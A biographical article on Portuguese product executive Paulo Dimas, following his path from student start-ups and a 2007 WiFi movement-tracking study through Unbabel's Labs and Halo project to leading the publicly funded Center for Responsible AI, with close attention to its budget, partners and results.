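# Paulo Dimas: his career from software start-ups to Portugal's Center for Responsible AI

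## Education and start-ups before 2015

Paulo Dimas is a Portuguese product executive and the chief executive of the Center for Responsible AI, a publicly funded consortium in which Portuguese start-ups, research centres, larger companies and a law firm develop AI products together. He came to the Center from Unbabel, the company that led the consortium, which he had joined in 2015. Unbabel is a translation business with roots in Lisbon that combines machine translation with human editors. Câmara Municipal de Gondomar's *Paulo Dimas*, a speaker's note from a municipality in northern Portugal, describes him as an entrepreneur and product manager. Before joining Unbabel, he spent more than twenty years in software companies, an advertising agency and his own start-ups.

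Two career-profile sites, The Org and me.sh (in *Paulo Dimas*), list most of Dimas's jobs, but neither gives dates for the companies he worked for before Unbabel, and me.sh's page reads like promotion. There is better evidence for his student days, in the history of an organisation he helped to start, and for his research, in a 2007 paper.

### Técnico and Junitec

Dimas studied at Instituto Superior Técnico, an engineering school in Lisbon, and finished in 1993, according to The Org. An undated biography from KuppingerCole, a German technology analyst firm, lists his background as artificial intelligence and interaction design, which is the design of how people operate a product. Neither profile includes the subject of his degree.

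While still a student, Dimas joined Junitec, Portugal's first junior enterprise, a student-run company that takes on projects for outside clients. He is usually counted as one of its co-founders, but according to Junitec's *About Us*, he was not among the five Técnico students who founded it on 6 February 1990. He joined the board in 1991 with Francisco Veloso and Pedro Conceição. Junitec's history describes all three as "becoming co-founders" at that point, although Veloso and Conceição were among the original five. According to Me.sh, Dimas also served as vice-president. In the year he joined the board, Junitec won a prize in a business ideas competition, the first in its list of awards.

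In a testimonial for Junitec, Dimas called helping to found it the most decisive moment of his path as an entrepreneur. He wrote that it taught him to solve difficult practical problems by building good teams, and to make mistakes quickly. Making mistakes quickly, he wrote, became a founding principle of Unbabel Labs, the small product research team he later led inside Unbabel. The testimonial was unlikely to be critical because it was for the student organisation's own website, and he wrote it decades after the events. It is still one of the few places where he explains how his early work shaped his later work.

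### Software companies and an advertising agency

Dimas appears to have worked first at SoftAidia, then at Neurónio, then at Tribal DDB Lisboa, the Lisbon office of an international digital advertising agency, and then at Ubiquity.org. This is the best available order, but it is inferred only from his profile on The Org, which appears to list his jobs with the newest first.

He moved back and forth between engineering and design roles. He was chief technology officer at Neurónio, development director at Tribal DDB and a user experience designer at Ubiquity.org. The Org lists him as director of product at SoftAidia, which would mean deciding what the company should build, while me.sh lists him as production director, which would mean seeing that it got built. Neither site describes what SoftAidia, Neurónio or Ubiquity.org made.

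According to KuppingerCole's biography, Dimas has led teams of designers and engineers on projects for major media and telecommunications companies and has 20 years of experience.

### Tracking movement on a university campus

By 2007 Dimas was also doing research at Técnico. KuppingerCole lists him as an invited researcher at the school's Design Studio, and a 2007 paper gives his affiliation as IN+, Técnico's centre for research on innovation, technology and policy. That paper is the most detailed surviving account of his work before Unbabel. *Measurability, Representation and Interpretation of Spatial Usage in Knowledge-Sharing Environments* uses WiFi records to study how people use a university building. Dimas was the third of four co-authors, who included Heitor and Tomé. The paper was published in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Behaviour Monitoring and Interpretation* (Gottfried, 2007)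 for a meeting in Osnabrück, Germany, that September.

To study how people moved through a building, architects had usually watched them or handed out questionnaires. Both methods are slow, intrusive and dependent on the observer. Técnico's campus already had 158 WiFi access points, including 18 in the civil engineering and architecture building. A software platform called FLUX* logged which laptops and handheld devices were at each access point every five minutes. From those logs, it could count the devices near an access point at a given moment and identify a flow when the same device appeared at a second access point within a set period.

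FLUX* collected data from January 2006, with interruptions. Over the teaching and examination period that the paper covers, it logged 553,759 traces from 2,683 devices in the building and about 2.4 million traces from 5,879 devices across the campus. About five thousand people used the building, so the sample covered more than half of them. Most people in the sample were students, because staff tended to use the wired network in their offices.

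The hard part was telling real movement from noise, because the areas covered by two antennas often overlap and a laptop sitting on a table can appear to move between them. The researchers walked through the building with a WiFi device and noted which antennas it picked up in each place. They then mapped each antenna's reach and marked the overlaps. They used these to estimate, for every pair of antennas, a rough probability that a device passing from the first to the second had really moved, and put the results in a table.

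The table is not symmetrical. If one antenna covers a small room and another covers that room plus a large hall around it, a device that switches from the small zone to the large one may not have moved, since it could have been within reach of both from the start. A switch the other way is better evidence of movement, because most of the large zone lies outside the room. A shorter gap between two sightings made it more likely that someone had just walked from one place to the other, and the researchers ignored gaps of more than 24 hours.

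They then sorted the rooms by what people did in them and drew the results as network graphs, nested rectangles and three-dimensional flows in Google Earth. The architecture building had the most wireless activity on campus. Most movement inside it ran through the computer lab, the students' common room and the main atrium, which students had taken over for group work when it had tables and chairs. Devices stayed for an average of 58 minutes in experimental labs and the rooms of teachers and researchers, compared with about 30 minutes in classrooms and social areas. Direct observation of people using WiFi in the building agreed with these patterns. Heitor and colleagues acknowledged that the main weakness was that an antenna's reach never matched the walls of a room. The worst case was the nine-metre-high atrium, where signals from several floors mixed.

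The 2007 paper does not list individual contributions, but Dimas and João Pedro Silva most likely supplied the tracking and visualisation, while Teresa Heitor and Ana Tomé supplied the theory of buildings. The paper cites two earlier papers on FLUX*, one of them from a 2006 networking conference in Amsterdam, both with Dimas as first author and Silva as a co-author. Silva, who was fourth author in 2007, worked at YDreams, a Portuguese technology company. Heitor and Tomé belonged to Técnico's institute for structures and construction, and the architectural half of the paper draws on Heitor's earlier work.

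He did not go on to an academic career. The *Paulo Dimas* page in an index of computer science authors lists nothing between the 2007 paper and one from 2019, by which time he was at Unbabel. The index is incomplete, since it omits both of the earlier FLUX* papers, but the twelve-year gap is consistent with his working in companies.

### TimeBI and time2me

Dimas co-founded TimeBI, a start-up that KuppingerCole describes as specialising in predicting and optimising time for "real time mobility services". Such services help people who are travelling, using current conditions instead of a fixed timetable. Prediction here would mean estimating how long something will take, and optimisation would mean using that estimate to choose a better time, route or order of tasks.

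TimeBI's product was time2me, a mobile application meant to save time for people who live in cities. KuppingerCole classes it as social software, a term for programs that work through contact among their users, so time2me probably depended in some way on what users shared with one another. The biography has no information on when TimeBI began, whether time2me predicted journeys, queues, appointments or all three, where its data came from, how good its predictions were, or whether it ever reached the public.

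The 2007 paper on FLUX* measured where people carried their devices, how they moved between places and how long they stayed. A service that promised to save city dwellers time would need similar measurements, but for streets instead of corridors. Neither the paper nor the biography mentions this connection, though, and TimeBI may have used quite different data.

### Wizi, Facesin, Iduka and Beyond NewsGen

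The profiles also list other companies from before Unbabel. Dimas was co-founder and chief executive of Wizi, which appears on both sites. He held the same positions at Facesin, according to me.sh alone, and sat on the board of Iduka. The entries give no dates or descriptions of what the companies sold, and the order in which he ran Wizi and Facesin is uncertain.

Dimas co-founded Beyond NewsGen, where, according to The Org, he ran content management projects for the media industry. A content management system is the software in which journalists write, edit and publish articles. Me.sh describes the company as using technology to "enhance news generation", but this looks like a guess from the name, and The Org's description is more believable. Google News Initiative's *Global Media Group increases collaboration between its media brands* describes a product called Newsgen as a content management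 system for news organisations. Some of the websites of Global Media Group, the Lisbon owner of the newspapers *Diário de Notícias* and *Jornal de Notícias*, ran on it before the group built a shared platform. The article does not mention Dimas or his company, so the link between the company and the product is plausible but rests only on the similar name and line of business.

The Org dates his arrival at Unbabel to September 2015.

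### MobiComp and Microsoft

The claim that Dimas founded the mobile software company MobiComp and worked at Microsoft, which bought it, lacks support. MobiComp started in Braga, in northern Portugal, in 2000 and sold software to mobile operators. Its main product, MobileKeeper, backed up the contents of a phone, restored them through a web page, and let people post from their phones to social networks. Another product, Active mTicker, ran a strip of personalised news along the bottom of an idle phone's screen. eWeek listed Vodafone and the dominant mobile carriers of Portugal and Saudi Arabia among the customers. Microsoft announced the purchase on 26 June 2008 without disclosing the price. PLMJ, the law firm that advised Microsoft, said Microsoft bought all of MobiComp's capital and called the deal the largest acquisition of a "new technology" company in Portugal.

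The Next Web's *Microsoft to buy Portugese mobile data company MobiComp* (2008) names Carlos Oliveira, Gastão Taveira and António Murta as MobiComp's founders. eWeek quoted Oliveira as co-founder and chief executive at the time of the sale. Banco de Portugal's official biography, *Carlos Nuno Oliveira*, also says he founded MobiComp in 2000 and Microsoft bought it in 2008. None of these accounts mentions Dimas.

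Dimas's professional biography at KuppingerCole introduced him as co-founder of TimeBI and did not mention MobiComp or Microsoft. Had he founded MobiComp, a profitable company with Vodafone as a customer, he would have had every reason to include it, and press reports from 2008 credit three other people with founding the company. Neither The Org nor me.sh lists MobiComp or Microsoft among his employers, but this is weaker evidence because both sites also omit TimeBI. He could have worked briefly for either company, though there is no evidence that he did.

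## Product work at Unbabel, 2015 to 2023

Dimas joined Unbabel as head of product and later became vice-president of product innovation. The team had 12 people when he arrived, as Dimas (2024) wrote in *Center for Responsible AI*, the announcement of a talk at Técnico. Vasco Pedro, who has a doctorate in language technologies from Carnegie Mellon University, had started the company with four others after a surfing trip in 2013, according to A Mensagem (2023), a Lisbon news site. The five founders spent the following winter at Y Combinator, a Californian programme that trains and invests in start-ups.

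### How the translation service works

Unbabel sells translation to other companies, many of which use it to answer their customers. A machine translation system first translates the text. A second program then estimates how good the translation is without a correct version to compare it with, a step called quality estimation. Translations that score well can go out unedited, and a human editor corrects the doubtful ones.

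If the program rates a bad translation highly, no editor sees it before the customer does. If the program is too strict, the company pays editors to read text that was already fine.

Unbabel had more than 60 people in its Lisbon office and another 50,000 helping around the world, according to Neowin's *A chat with Unbabel's CEO about AI-powered human-refined translation*, which appeared after a funding round in late 2016. Unbabel also integrated with Zendesk and Salesforce Service Cloud, which customer-service staff use to handle enquiries. By early 2019 it had 120 key clients in travel, e-commerce, gaming and technology and was translating more than 1.5 million words a day, according to Essential Business' *The Portuguese company that’s translating the world* (2019). More than half of its business was in the United States.

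The talk announcement credits Dimas with AI products that drove Unbabel's growth through three rounds of funding worth more than $100 million, and with helping the company into the top three of *Fast Company*'s most innovative enterprise companies in 2020. The announcement is a speaker's biography, so it emphasises his role, and it does not separate his contribution from anyone else's.

### Unbabel Labs and the four risks

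Dimas led Unbabel Labs, which a 2022 conference biography describes as a multidisciplinary team driven by "first principles and fast experimentation". Working from first principles means reasoning from the problem itself instead of copying existing products.

Dimas described the team's method in lecture slides from 2024 and 2026. Labs put AI first, so each project began with what AI might make possible and set very ambitious targets. The team asked what job the customer needed done, because people often ask for a feature when they want a result. For example, a company that asks for faster translators may really want its customers to stop waiting for replies. Labs then tried the product with three to five reference customers, meaning companies willing to use it early and vouch for it if it worked. With so few customers, a team can watch each one closely and change the product quickly, but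 companies that volunteer for an unfinished product may be more patient than later customers.

Dimas also teaches four risks that can sink a product:

- **Value:** customers may not want it.
- **Usability:** customers may want it but fail to work out how to use it.
- **Feasibility:** the team may be unable to build it with the people, time and technology it has.
- **Viability:** it may work and still make no sense as a business.

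He did not invent the list. *Desirability, Viability, Feasibility, Sustainability*, an essay by a former start-up investor, describes much the same risks and calls the first one desirability.

Gil Coelho, a master's student at Técnico, used Unbabel as a case study of how technology companies think about these four risks. He interviewed experts and turned their answers into a Bayesian network for each risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each factor changes the probability of others, so a team could enter what it knows about a product and see how likely it is to fail. Coelho found that the models behaved coherently and could apply to different kinds of business, which is an easier test than predicting which of a company's products will fail.

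### Translating live chat

The worked example in Dimas's slides is Unbabel's translation of live customer-service chat. A customer writes in one language, a support agent reads and answers in another, and each sees only their own. According to the slides, Unbabel developed the product between 2016 and 2018, and its volume was 2.5 million messages a month. At ten words a message, that would be 25 million words, more than half of Unbabel's monthly total in early 2019, though the two figures may come from different years.

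Chat is awkward for a service built around human editors, because chat users expect an answer within seconds, which leaves little time to correct the draft. The service therefore relies more on the machine translation and the quality estimate. Chat messages are also short and full of typing errors, and some, such as "it still doesn't work", make sense only to someone who has read the earlier messages.

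The product illustrates the four risks. It is valuable because it lets clients serve customers whose language no agent speaks. It is usable if agents can stay in the program they already use, which the links to Zendesk and Salesforce help them do. It is feasible if machine translation is good enough at that speed, and viable if it costs a client less than hiring native speakers for every language.

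Labs later worked on other language products. *Cultural Transcreation with LLMs as a new product*, a conference paper Dimas wrote with nine colleagues, describes Unbabel's use of large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language) for transcreation. Transcreation adapts a text to another culture, changing references and tone where a faithful translation would not have the intended effect.

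### Halo

The best-known project from Labs was Halo, which lets a person hold a conversation without speaking or typing. It had little to do with translation. Pedro had the idea in 2016 during a boring meeting, when he wondered whether he could answer messages silently. He took it to Dimas, who led the work as a side project with interns and part-time staff. Around 2021, Dimas pressed Pedro to put more money and people into Halo, and it later became one of the Center for Responsible AI's products.

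The team first tried electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, and gave it up as too noisy. It switched to electromyography (EMG), which measures electrical activity in muscles, again through sensors on the skin. In the version that patients use, a conversation goes like this:

1. Someone sends the user a WhatsApp message, or speaks to them while the phone transcribes the words.
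2. A language model drafts several possible replies.
3. The user hears the replies through headphones.
4. The user picks one by tensing a muscle, usually by moving an eyebrow, and a headband detects the contraction.
5. The app sends the reply as text or speaks it aloud, in a copy of the user's own voice if old recordings exist.

The team's "AI persona" is meant to make the drafts sound like the user. Catarina Farinha, who manages AI research at Labs, describes it in *Augmenting Human Communication with AI* (2025) as a language model with a searchable store of facts about one person's convictions, preferences, relationships and past conversations. When a question comes in, the system looks up the relevant entries and gives them to the model along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A new user starts with a questionnaire, and the team adds information from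 relatives and therapists. OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrites the answers in a simple, consistent form. Later, the system can generate quizzes on the subjects where the persona did worst.

### "Thought alone"

In 2023 the technology site TechCrunch asked in a headline whether this was communication "using thought alone". Pedro has encouraged the idea, saying in The VC Corner's *From sci-fi to reality* that Halo turns "bioelectrical signals from your brain" into language. That is incorrect, because EMG sensors on an arm or forehead detect muscle contractions. A person who cannot contract any muscle cannot use them. Unbabel's *Silently Controlled Language Generation*, the product's web page, refers only to "patterns of bioelectrical signals", which is accurate because muscles also produce such signals, but is easy to misread.

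Accounts of the 2023 prototype also disagree about how much information Pedro's muscles conveyed. *Product innovation in a hyper-growth era*, Samsung Next's page for a recorded lesson by Dimas, calls Dimas an innovator in AI and geolocation, so neither he nor Pedro came to this work from neuroscience. Reporters had to make sense of a demonstration that looked like mind reading. SlashGear's *This New AI Technology Could Give You Almost Telepathic Communication Abilities* retells TechCrunch's test, in which someone texted Pedro to ask what coffee he had drunk that morning. In SlashGear's version, Pedro thought of the phrase "black coffee" and his arm muscles responded in a way the sensors could interpret. In A Mensagem's simpler account, the model offered possible answers and Pedro selected one with a tiny contraction of his hand. A Mensagem's account is more believable because it matches how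 the team has explained Halo since. Both could be true if Pedro had learned to tense his arm in set ways that steered the model.

Words per minute would be a poor measure of how fast a person can express their own words with Halo, because the model writes the replies. If Halo offers four replies, choosing one gives the system two bits of information, whether the reply is three words long or thirty.

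Some devices do read the brain, but they require surgery. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, a 2026 study, followed a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. Electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech picked up his attempts to talk. Over 19 months he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, spoke more than 183,000 sentences and kept a full-time job. Halo is far less powerful, but it appeals because patients can put it on without surgery.

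### Demonstrations and patients

Pedro and Dimas first showed Halo in public in San Francisco in May 2023. Dimas put the messaging app Telegram on a big screen, and Pedro stood blindfolded with his back to it while someone typed a question about his favourite Portuguese food. After a few seconds the screen showed an answer about grilled sardines with roasted potatoes. The audience could not see that Pedro was wearing sensor sleeves from Mahmoud Tavakoli's laboratory at the University of Coimbra. The account in A Mensagem comes from Jonathan Littman, who organised the event and another in Lisbon three weeks later, so he was not a neutral observer. That November the team opened an afternoon session in the main arena of Web Summit, a large technology conference in Lisbon, before more than 8,000 people by Farinha's count.

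By then the team had a more serious use in mind, which was helping people with ALS communicate. People with ALS often lose their speech while their minds stay clear. Many communicate through an eye tracker, a camera that follows their gaze as they pick out letters one by one. In a talk transcribed in Mindstone's *Halo*, a member of the Halo team shows a video of a patient answering whether he is married. The process looks slow even at about three times its real speed. Eye trackers also need recalibrating when the light changes, which makes them inconvenient to take outdoors. An early tester with ALS found Halo a massive improvement, according to A Mensagem. Wider testing began in autumn 2023 with the Champalimaud Foundation, a Lisbon medical research centre.

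Luís Oliveira, who had lost his speech to ALS in early 2023 and has since died, demonstrated Halo in May 2024 at AI for Good, a United Nations summit. *PRR Projects*, from INESC-ID, a Lisbon computing institute that worked on Halo, calls him the first ALS patient to do so. According to AI for Good's account, Pedro presented the system. A colleague introduced only as Paulo, almost certainly Dimas, typed the questions in Portuguese. Asked how he felt, Oliveira said he was honoured and very excited to be there, and he then took questions from the audience. He spoke in his own voice, which an OpenAI model had rebuilt from recordings such as voice messages to his wife. He began to cry, which the team had not expected.

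That year Halo also won an innovation award from the Portuguese magazine *Exame Informática*, as INESC-ID's *Restoring Voices* reported. In December Alex Hern, a journalist from *The Economist*, came to Lisbon to meet another patient who used Halo. He found it astonishing, but also "a long way from perfect".

Actual use was still small. Pedro spoke of pilots at several organisations in Portugal and of scaling up clinical trials. According to the more modest account in the later Mindstone talk, some families were using Halo and the team spoke daily with the Portuguese ALS association, but the product still had bugs, and Hospital de São João, which was meant to adopt it, did not have it yet. None of these accounts includes trial results, such as how quickly patients could communicate with Halo compared with an eye tracker.

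The commercial plans were well ahead of this. Farinha's slides of February 2025 proposed a subscription of €100 a month and valued the ALS market in Europe and the United States at €84 million a year, which assumes that all 70,000 potential customers subscribe. The plan was to expand to people with Parkinson's disease and other disorders, and then to healthy users. The slides label the business model "very much WIP" (work in progress).

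### Who chooses the words

In October 2024, after a user called vasco_ posted about Halo on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, commenters raised the fair question of whose sentence it is when a patient moves an eyebrow and the model writes the words. One wanted to see interviews with patients, using the eye trackers they already had, about whether Halo's speech accurately reflected their intentions. Another wrote that it "might be a really fancy autocorrect".

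Several commenters in the thread that vasco_ started wrongly assumed that the headband used EEG, and argued that a few sensors on the scalp could never pick out speech. They were probably right about EEG, but Halo does not attempt this. It reads only the user's choice, so all of its wording must come from somewhere else, which makes the worry about authorship stronger. A tired patient might accept a reply that is roughly right to avoid spelling it out letter by letter. This hardly matters for a remark about sardines, but it would matter a great deal if a doctor were asking about consent to treatment.

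The team responds that the user stays in control, because the user hears several options and Halo sends nothing until the user accepts it. People who pair Halo with an eye tracker can also edit a suggestion or write their own reply, and the system records both the suggestion and what the user preferred to improve later suggestions.

This is a good solution for people who can still use an eye tracker. It is weaker for someone who has only the headband and can reject every option but cannot say what was missing. A better persona does not fully solve the problem, because a reply that sounds just like the patient is harder to reject when it is slightly wrong, and some of the persona's information comes from relatives. The team could assess how serious this is from its records of edits, which would show how often users accept a suggestion unchanged, edit it or discard it. Neither the talk nor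 Farinha's slides include those numbers.

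## Founding and running the Center for Responsible AI, 2021 to 2025

The Center began as a proposal for a grant from the Recovery and Resilience Plan (PRR), Portugal's programme for spending the European Union's post-pandemic recovery funds. The PRR offered grants to large alliances of companies and research centres that would turn research into exports. According to Business IT, a Portuguese trade publication, Unbabel led one of these alliances and proposed the first centre for responsible AI, meaning ethical technology that does not harm people. Unbabel presented its partners in March 2022 and had won the grant by November.

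Dimas announced the award at that month's Web Summit, according to CISUC (2022), a computing research centre in Coimbra and one of the partners. The consortium promised 21 new AI products, more than 210 skilled jobs, 132 master's degrees and doctorates, and €250 million in exports by 2030. In Unbabel's (2022) press release, Dimas said the centre would be the world's largest for responsible AI, but the release does not compare it with any other.

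It is not clear how much of the bid was Dimas's own work. He spoke for the consortium after it won, but accounts of the bid credit Unbabel as a company, and none names the person who had the idea or wrote the application. He had some experience of this kind of partnership. In a 2020 paper in the ACL Anthology, he and four co-authors described MAIA, a project to build multilingual assistants for customer-service agents. Unbabel led the project with Carnegie Mellon University and two Lisbon research institutes that later joined the Center. Two of his co-authors, André Martins and Helena Moniz, also later held posts there.

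### The board and the chief executive

Unbabel announced the Center's governing bodies on 17 May 2023 in *Responsible artificial intelligence in Portugal appoints board*. José Manuel Fonseca de Moura, a Carnegie Mellon professor who directs the university's partnership with Portugal, chaired the General Council. Dimas sat on the four-person Executive Committee with Martins, André Eiras dos Santos of the digital physiotherapy company Sword Health, and Nuno André, the Center's financial director. The Scientific Council included the neuroscientist António Damásio. The three-person Ethics Council included Pedro Conceição of the United Nations, probably the same person who joined Junitec's board with Dimas in 1991.

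According to The Org, Dimas became chief executive in April 2023, a month before this announcement, which gives only his Unbabel title. Either the press release left out his new job or The Org's date is slightly early. He held the post by March 2024, when *Wednesdays@DEI* (2024), Instituto Superior Técnico's notice for one of his talks, described him as both the Center's chief executive and an Unbabel vice-president.

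No source explains why the post went to a product executive rather than a researcher. The most likely reason is that Unbabel led the consortium and the Center had promised products, which Dimas knew how to make. The Center included eight research institutes, but their research was supposed to serve the products.

People from organisations that received the money held many of the seats. Nuno André also coordinated incentives at Unbabel, and INESC-ID's project page lists Martins as Unbabel's vice-president of AI research, so three of the four Executive Committee members had ties to the company. Unbabel's chief executive, Vasco Pedro, sat on the General Council with a co-founder of Feedzai, another consortium member. Moniz, on the Ethics Council, listed an Unbabel address in a 2024 paper. These ties made the councils a weaker check on the project than a board of outsiders, although it is normal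 for members to run their own consortium.

### Money, partners and dates

The total budget was about €77 million, and the state paid for two-thirds of it. The project sheet published by Vieira de Almeida (VdA), the consortium's law firm, lists an eligible investment of €77,287,829. INESC-ID's later project sheet, from February 2026, lists a total of €77,718,110. The state provided €51.49 million, all of it as a grant, according to Mais Transparência, the Portuguese state's transparency portal. The members had to provide the remaining €26 million or so. The "€78 million" in the press releases is therefore the total budget, although some partners described it as public funding.

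The subsidy rate averaged two-thirds but varied between members. Sword Health expected €8.4 million towards an investment of €17 million, or about half, according to ECO News' *Sword Health proposed to take over leadership of Unbabel’s AI consortium* (2025). By August 2025 the state had paid out €37.75 million. Unbabel had received the most, €14.13 million, followed by Sword Health with €6.57 million and the language technology company Priberam with €2.38 million. By May 2026 total payments had reached €42.71 million, or 83% of the grant.

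One official aim was territorial cohesion, or spreading investment beyond the richest cities. Mais Transparência lists €27.76 million of the grant under Lisbon and €12.08 million under Porto, leaving less than a quarter for the other seven municipalities.

Sources give different numbers of partners, mostly because they count different things. The November 2022 announcement listed 25 partners, made up of 11 start-ups, eight research centres, one law firm and five large companies and hospital groups. One start-up, Apres, was missing from the list by May 2023, but the project sheets kept the figure of 25. INESC-ID's project page gives the long list but also refers to "a consortium of 14 partners". The page doesn't explain the smaller figure, which may cover only members with a formal share of the budget. ECO News counted 12 members in October 2025 and left out VdA, which had a budget of €685,312.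 Membership also changed. Slides that Farinha used in 2025 at Nova SBE, a Lisbon business school, no longer listed Feedzai among the developers.

*The Center for Responsible AI Project* (Henriques, Farinha and colleagues, 2024), a two-page description that Dimas co-wrote, gives the project's length as 39 months but its dates as October 2021 to December 2025, which is 51 months. Counting back 39 months from the end of 2025 gives October 2022, just before the announcement of the award. The shorter figure therefore probably covers the funded work itself, and the earlier official start may have let members claim money they had already spent. The end date later moved to 30 June 2026.

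### Fairness, explainability and sustainability

The Center defines responsible AI by three pillars, which Bruno Martins, who coordinates INESC-ID's part of the project, explained in an INESC-ID article. Fairness means that a system does not discriminate against groups of people. Explainability means that people can understand how it reached a decision. Sustainability means keeping computing and energy use down without reducing the system's performance.

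A bank's fraud filter is unfair if it blocks honest customers of one nationality twice as often as others, even if it catches most of the fraud. A program that suggests a diagnosis code for a hospital record is more explainable if it highlights the sentence it relied on, so that a doctor can check the suggestion without rereading the whole file. A company makes its AI more sustainable when it replaces a very large model with a small one that sorts customers' emails just as accurately using a fraction of the electricity.

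Unbabel added privacy to the list as a fourth principle in its 2023 announcement, and privacy is also one of the Center's five areas of research. The pillars can conflict. A small, energy-efficient model may make more mistakes on dialects or rare diseases, so a team that cuts energy use needs to check that it has not made the product less fair.

### How a product pod works

Most of the Center's work takes place in product pods, small groups in which a start-up, one or more research centres and a prospective customer develop one product together. The start-up brings a problem that is holding its product back, the researchers work on that problem, and the customer tries out the result. Henriques and colleagues describe the aim as shortening the time between an early laboratory result and something a company can sell. The Center also funds research that has no immediate product.

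Priberam's pod is building a tool for discharging patients from hospital. When a patient goes home, a doctor has to write up the stay and someone has to code it, which means translating the diagnoses and treatments into standard codes. This is slow work with free text full of abbreviations. The pod divides it up roughly as follows:

1. Priberam builds the software and decides what it should do for the doctor.
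2. INESC-ID contributes research on processing clinical language, through a Priberam initiative called PCARE.
3. Two hospital partners supply the setting and the users. One is São João, a large public hospital in Porto. The other is most likely Luz Saúde, a private group and the only other hospital operator among the consortium's industry partners.

A start-up would struggle to get this far alone, because it needs doctors willing to put up with an unfinished product and a hospital willing to trust it with sensitive records. Working with two hospitals also helps, because software fitted to the habits of one hospital's doctors may work badly for another's. Priberam invested €3.96 million in the project, according to its *NextGenAI*, though that figure covers all of its work in the Center.

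The Portuguese news agency Lusa published two articles from a July 2026 interview with Dimas. In one, *Portugal* (2026), he reviewed the Center's results. In the other, he said that Priberam's product had increased doctors' productivity at coding clinical records by 100%. The gain applies only to that task, so if the figure is taken literally, a doctor who spent half an hour a day on coding would save 15 minutes. Dimas gave no error rate, which a hospital would want because fast coding is of little use if someone has to correct it later.

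### What the Center promised and what it delivered

The Center promised 21 products by 2025, and Henriques and colleagues still wrote of "more than 20" in June 2024, when it had 18 pods. Dimas's lecture slides of March 2026 show 18 products. He gave the same number to Lusa in July and added a nineteenth, Green Score, which concerns the energy efficiency of AI models. The Center therefore finished two or three products short and about six months late. None of the accounts identifies the missing products, but the departure of Apres, and perhaps of Feedzai, may account for some of them.

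On most other measures it came close to its targets or passed them.

| Measure | Planned | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 21 | 18, plus Green Score (July 2026) |
| Total investment | About €77 million | €66 million (March 2026) |
| Skilled jobs | About 215 | 163 (June 2024) |
| Doctorates | About 50 | 45 (July 2026) |
| Master's degrees | About 80 | 94 (July 2026) |
| Patents | 20 | 25 (July 2026) |
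| Exports | More than €217 million | None given; €39 million turnover forecast for 2027 |

The exports matter most because they were the economic case for the grant, but they are also the least proven. The €39 million is a forecast of turnover, which includes sales inside Portugal. If the €250 million target given in the press releases means total exports up to 2030, sales would have to grow by about a third every year from €39 million in 2027, and all of them would have to be exports. That is possible for young software companies, but Dimas's claim that "we are already seeing a return on this investment" was premature.

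He had better evidence for individual products. About 200 patients at São João used Sword Health's physiotherapy at home after surgery or a stroke, and their waits were 97% shorter than before. In Cova da Beira, in Portugal's interior, some patients who had faced a two-year wait started within ten days. These are large improvements in access, but they do not show whether patients recovered as well as they would have with a physiotherapist in the room. Dimas said that NeuralShift, which makes software for legal work, was growing tenfold a year, but the company had not yet reached €1 million in annual turnover.

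### Grading its own products

The March 2026 slides also grade 14 of the products with traffic-light colours on the four product risks that Dimas teaches and on a fifth heading, responsible AI. All 14 are green on responsible AI, and one is red on both value and viability.

The red marks are probably honest, since a chief executive has little reason to tell an audience that a product is failing. They also fit what Dimas told Lusa about products having to be used or die. It would be even more useful to know how the four or five ungraded products were doing, because weak products are the easiest to leave out.

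The row of greens is much less informative, because a mark that every product gets cannot help a buyer choose between them. A product team can find out whether customers want something by trying to sell it, but it can easily miss unfairness unless it checks for it, for instance by comparing error rates for men and women or for native and foreign speakers. The green marks would mean more if the slides showed those results. The Center also has an interest in its products getting good marks, because responsible AI is its name and the reason it received the grant. The products may all deserve their marks, but the slides are weak evidence that they do.

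Nobody outside the consortium appears to have published an evaluation of the products, or a detailed criticism of the spending for Dimas to answer. Mais Transparência lists a "final evaluation score" of 0.0 for the project, but this is almost certainly an empty field, and the score is for applications, not results. IAPMEI, the public agency that coordinates this part of the PRR, oversees the project, but payment records show only that money was paid. A critic would most obviously ask about Unbabel, which had received €14.13 million in public money by the time the American company TransPerfect bought it in 2025.

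### Applying the EU AI Act in Portugal

The Center also promised to influence regulation. While the European Union was preparing the AI Act, which sets duties for artificial intelligence according to risk, the Center released a letter with recommendations. After the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, the work turned to how Portugal should apply it. This work took place mainly through a separate project called BridgeAI.

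Three young science managers, António Novais and Nuno André from Unbabel and Joana Lamego from the Champalimaud Foundation, came up with the idea for BridgeAI (Lusa, 2024). Moniz led the project, which aimed to give public officials practical advice on the Act. Portugal's national science foundation funded it for a year. *The BridgeAI Project* (Moniz, Lamego and colleagues, 2024), its published description, lists Dimas eighth of nine authors, so he probably had a supporting role.

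The plan was for six working groups of about seven people to prepare for six months and then meet for a three-day workshop in Lisbon. The first group wrote case studies of the Center's products, and the others used them to work on risk assessment tools, ethics, the Act's overlap with other rules, training, and lessons from outside the EU. Working from real products is sensible, because a legal duty that looks clear on paper can be hard to apply to an actual hospital tool. But it also meant that the advice relied on examples from companies subject to the Act, which might prefer examples that made their products look easy to approve. Some partners had no product to defend, such as the Alan Turing Institute in Britain and Anacom, Portugal's communications regulator.

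The team presented BridgeAI to a parliamentary committee in June 2024, according to the Champalimaud Foundation (2024), and held a public event that October. Moniz wanted the advice to reach ordinary people as well as officials. "How will my aunt in the Azores understand it?" she asked in INESC-ID's *Bridge AI is at full speed*. The recommendations included red teams, specialists who attack a product to find its weaknesses. They also included a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new systems under supervision before releasing them, and a survey of what citizens know about AI.

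VdA did the Center's most practical legal work. Its *Beyond the AI Act*, nearly 80 pages long and published in July 2026, guides organisations through the design, development and use of an AI system, including which practices the Act bans and what it requires of high-risk systems. It also covers data protection, cybersecurity, intellectual property and contracts, which a start-up selling to a hospital must deal with even if its product is not high-risk under the Act.

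## Role and public positions since the sale of Unbabel, 2025 to 2026

On 22 August 2025 TransPerfect, an American translation company with about 8,000 employees, announced that it had bought Unbabel for an undisclosed price. Unbabel's chief executive, Vasco Pedro, called it a "total acquisition" in an interview with ECO News (*US company TransPerfect acquires Unbabel*). Baker Botts (2025), the law firm that advised the buyer, described a narrower deal in which TransPerfect took Unbabel's AI platform and language models, its customer relationships and "select employees". The law firm's version is more believable because it fits what happened next. In an asset sale, the buyer takes the parts it wants and the old company keeps its debts.

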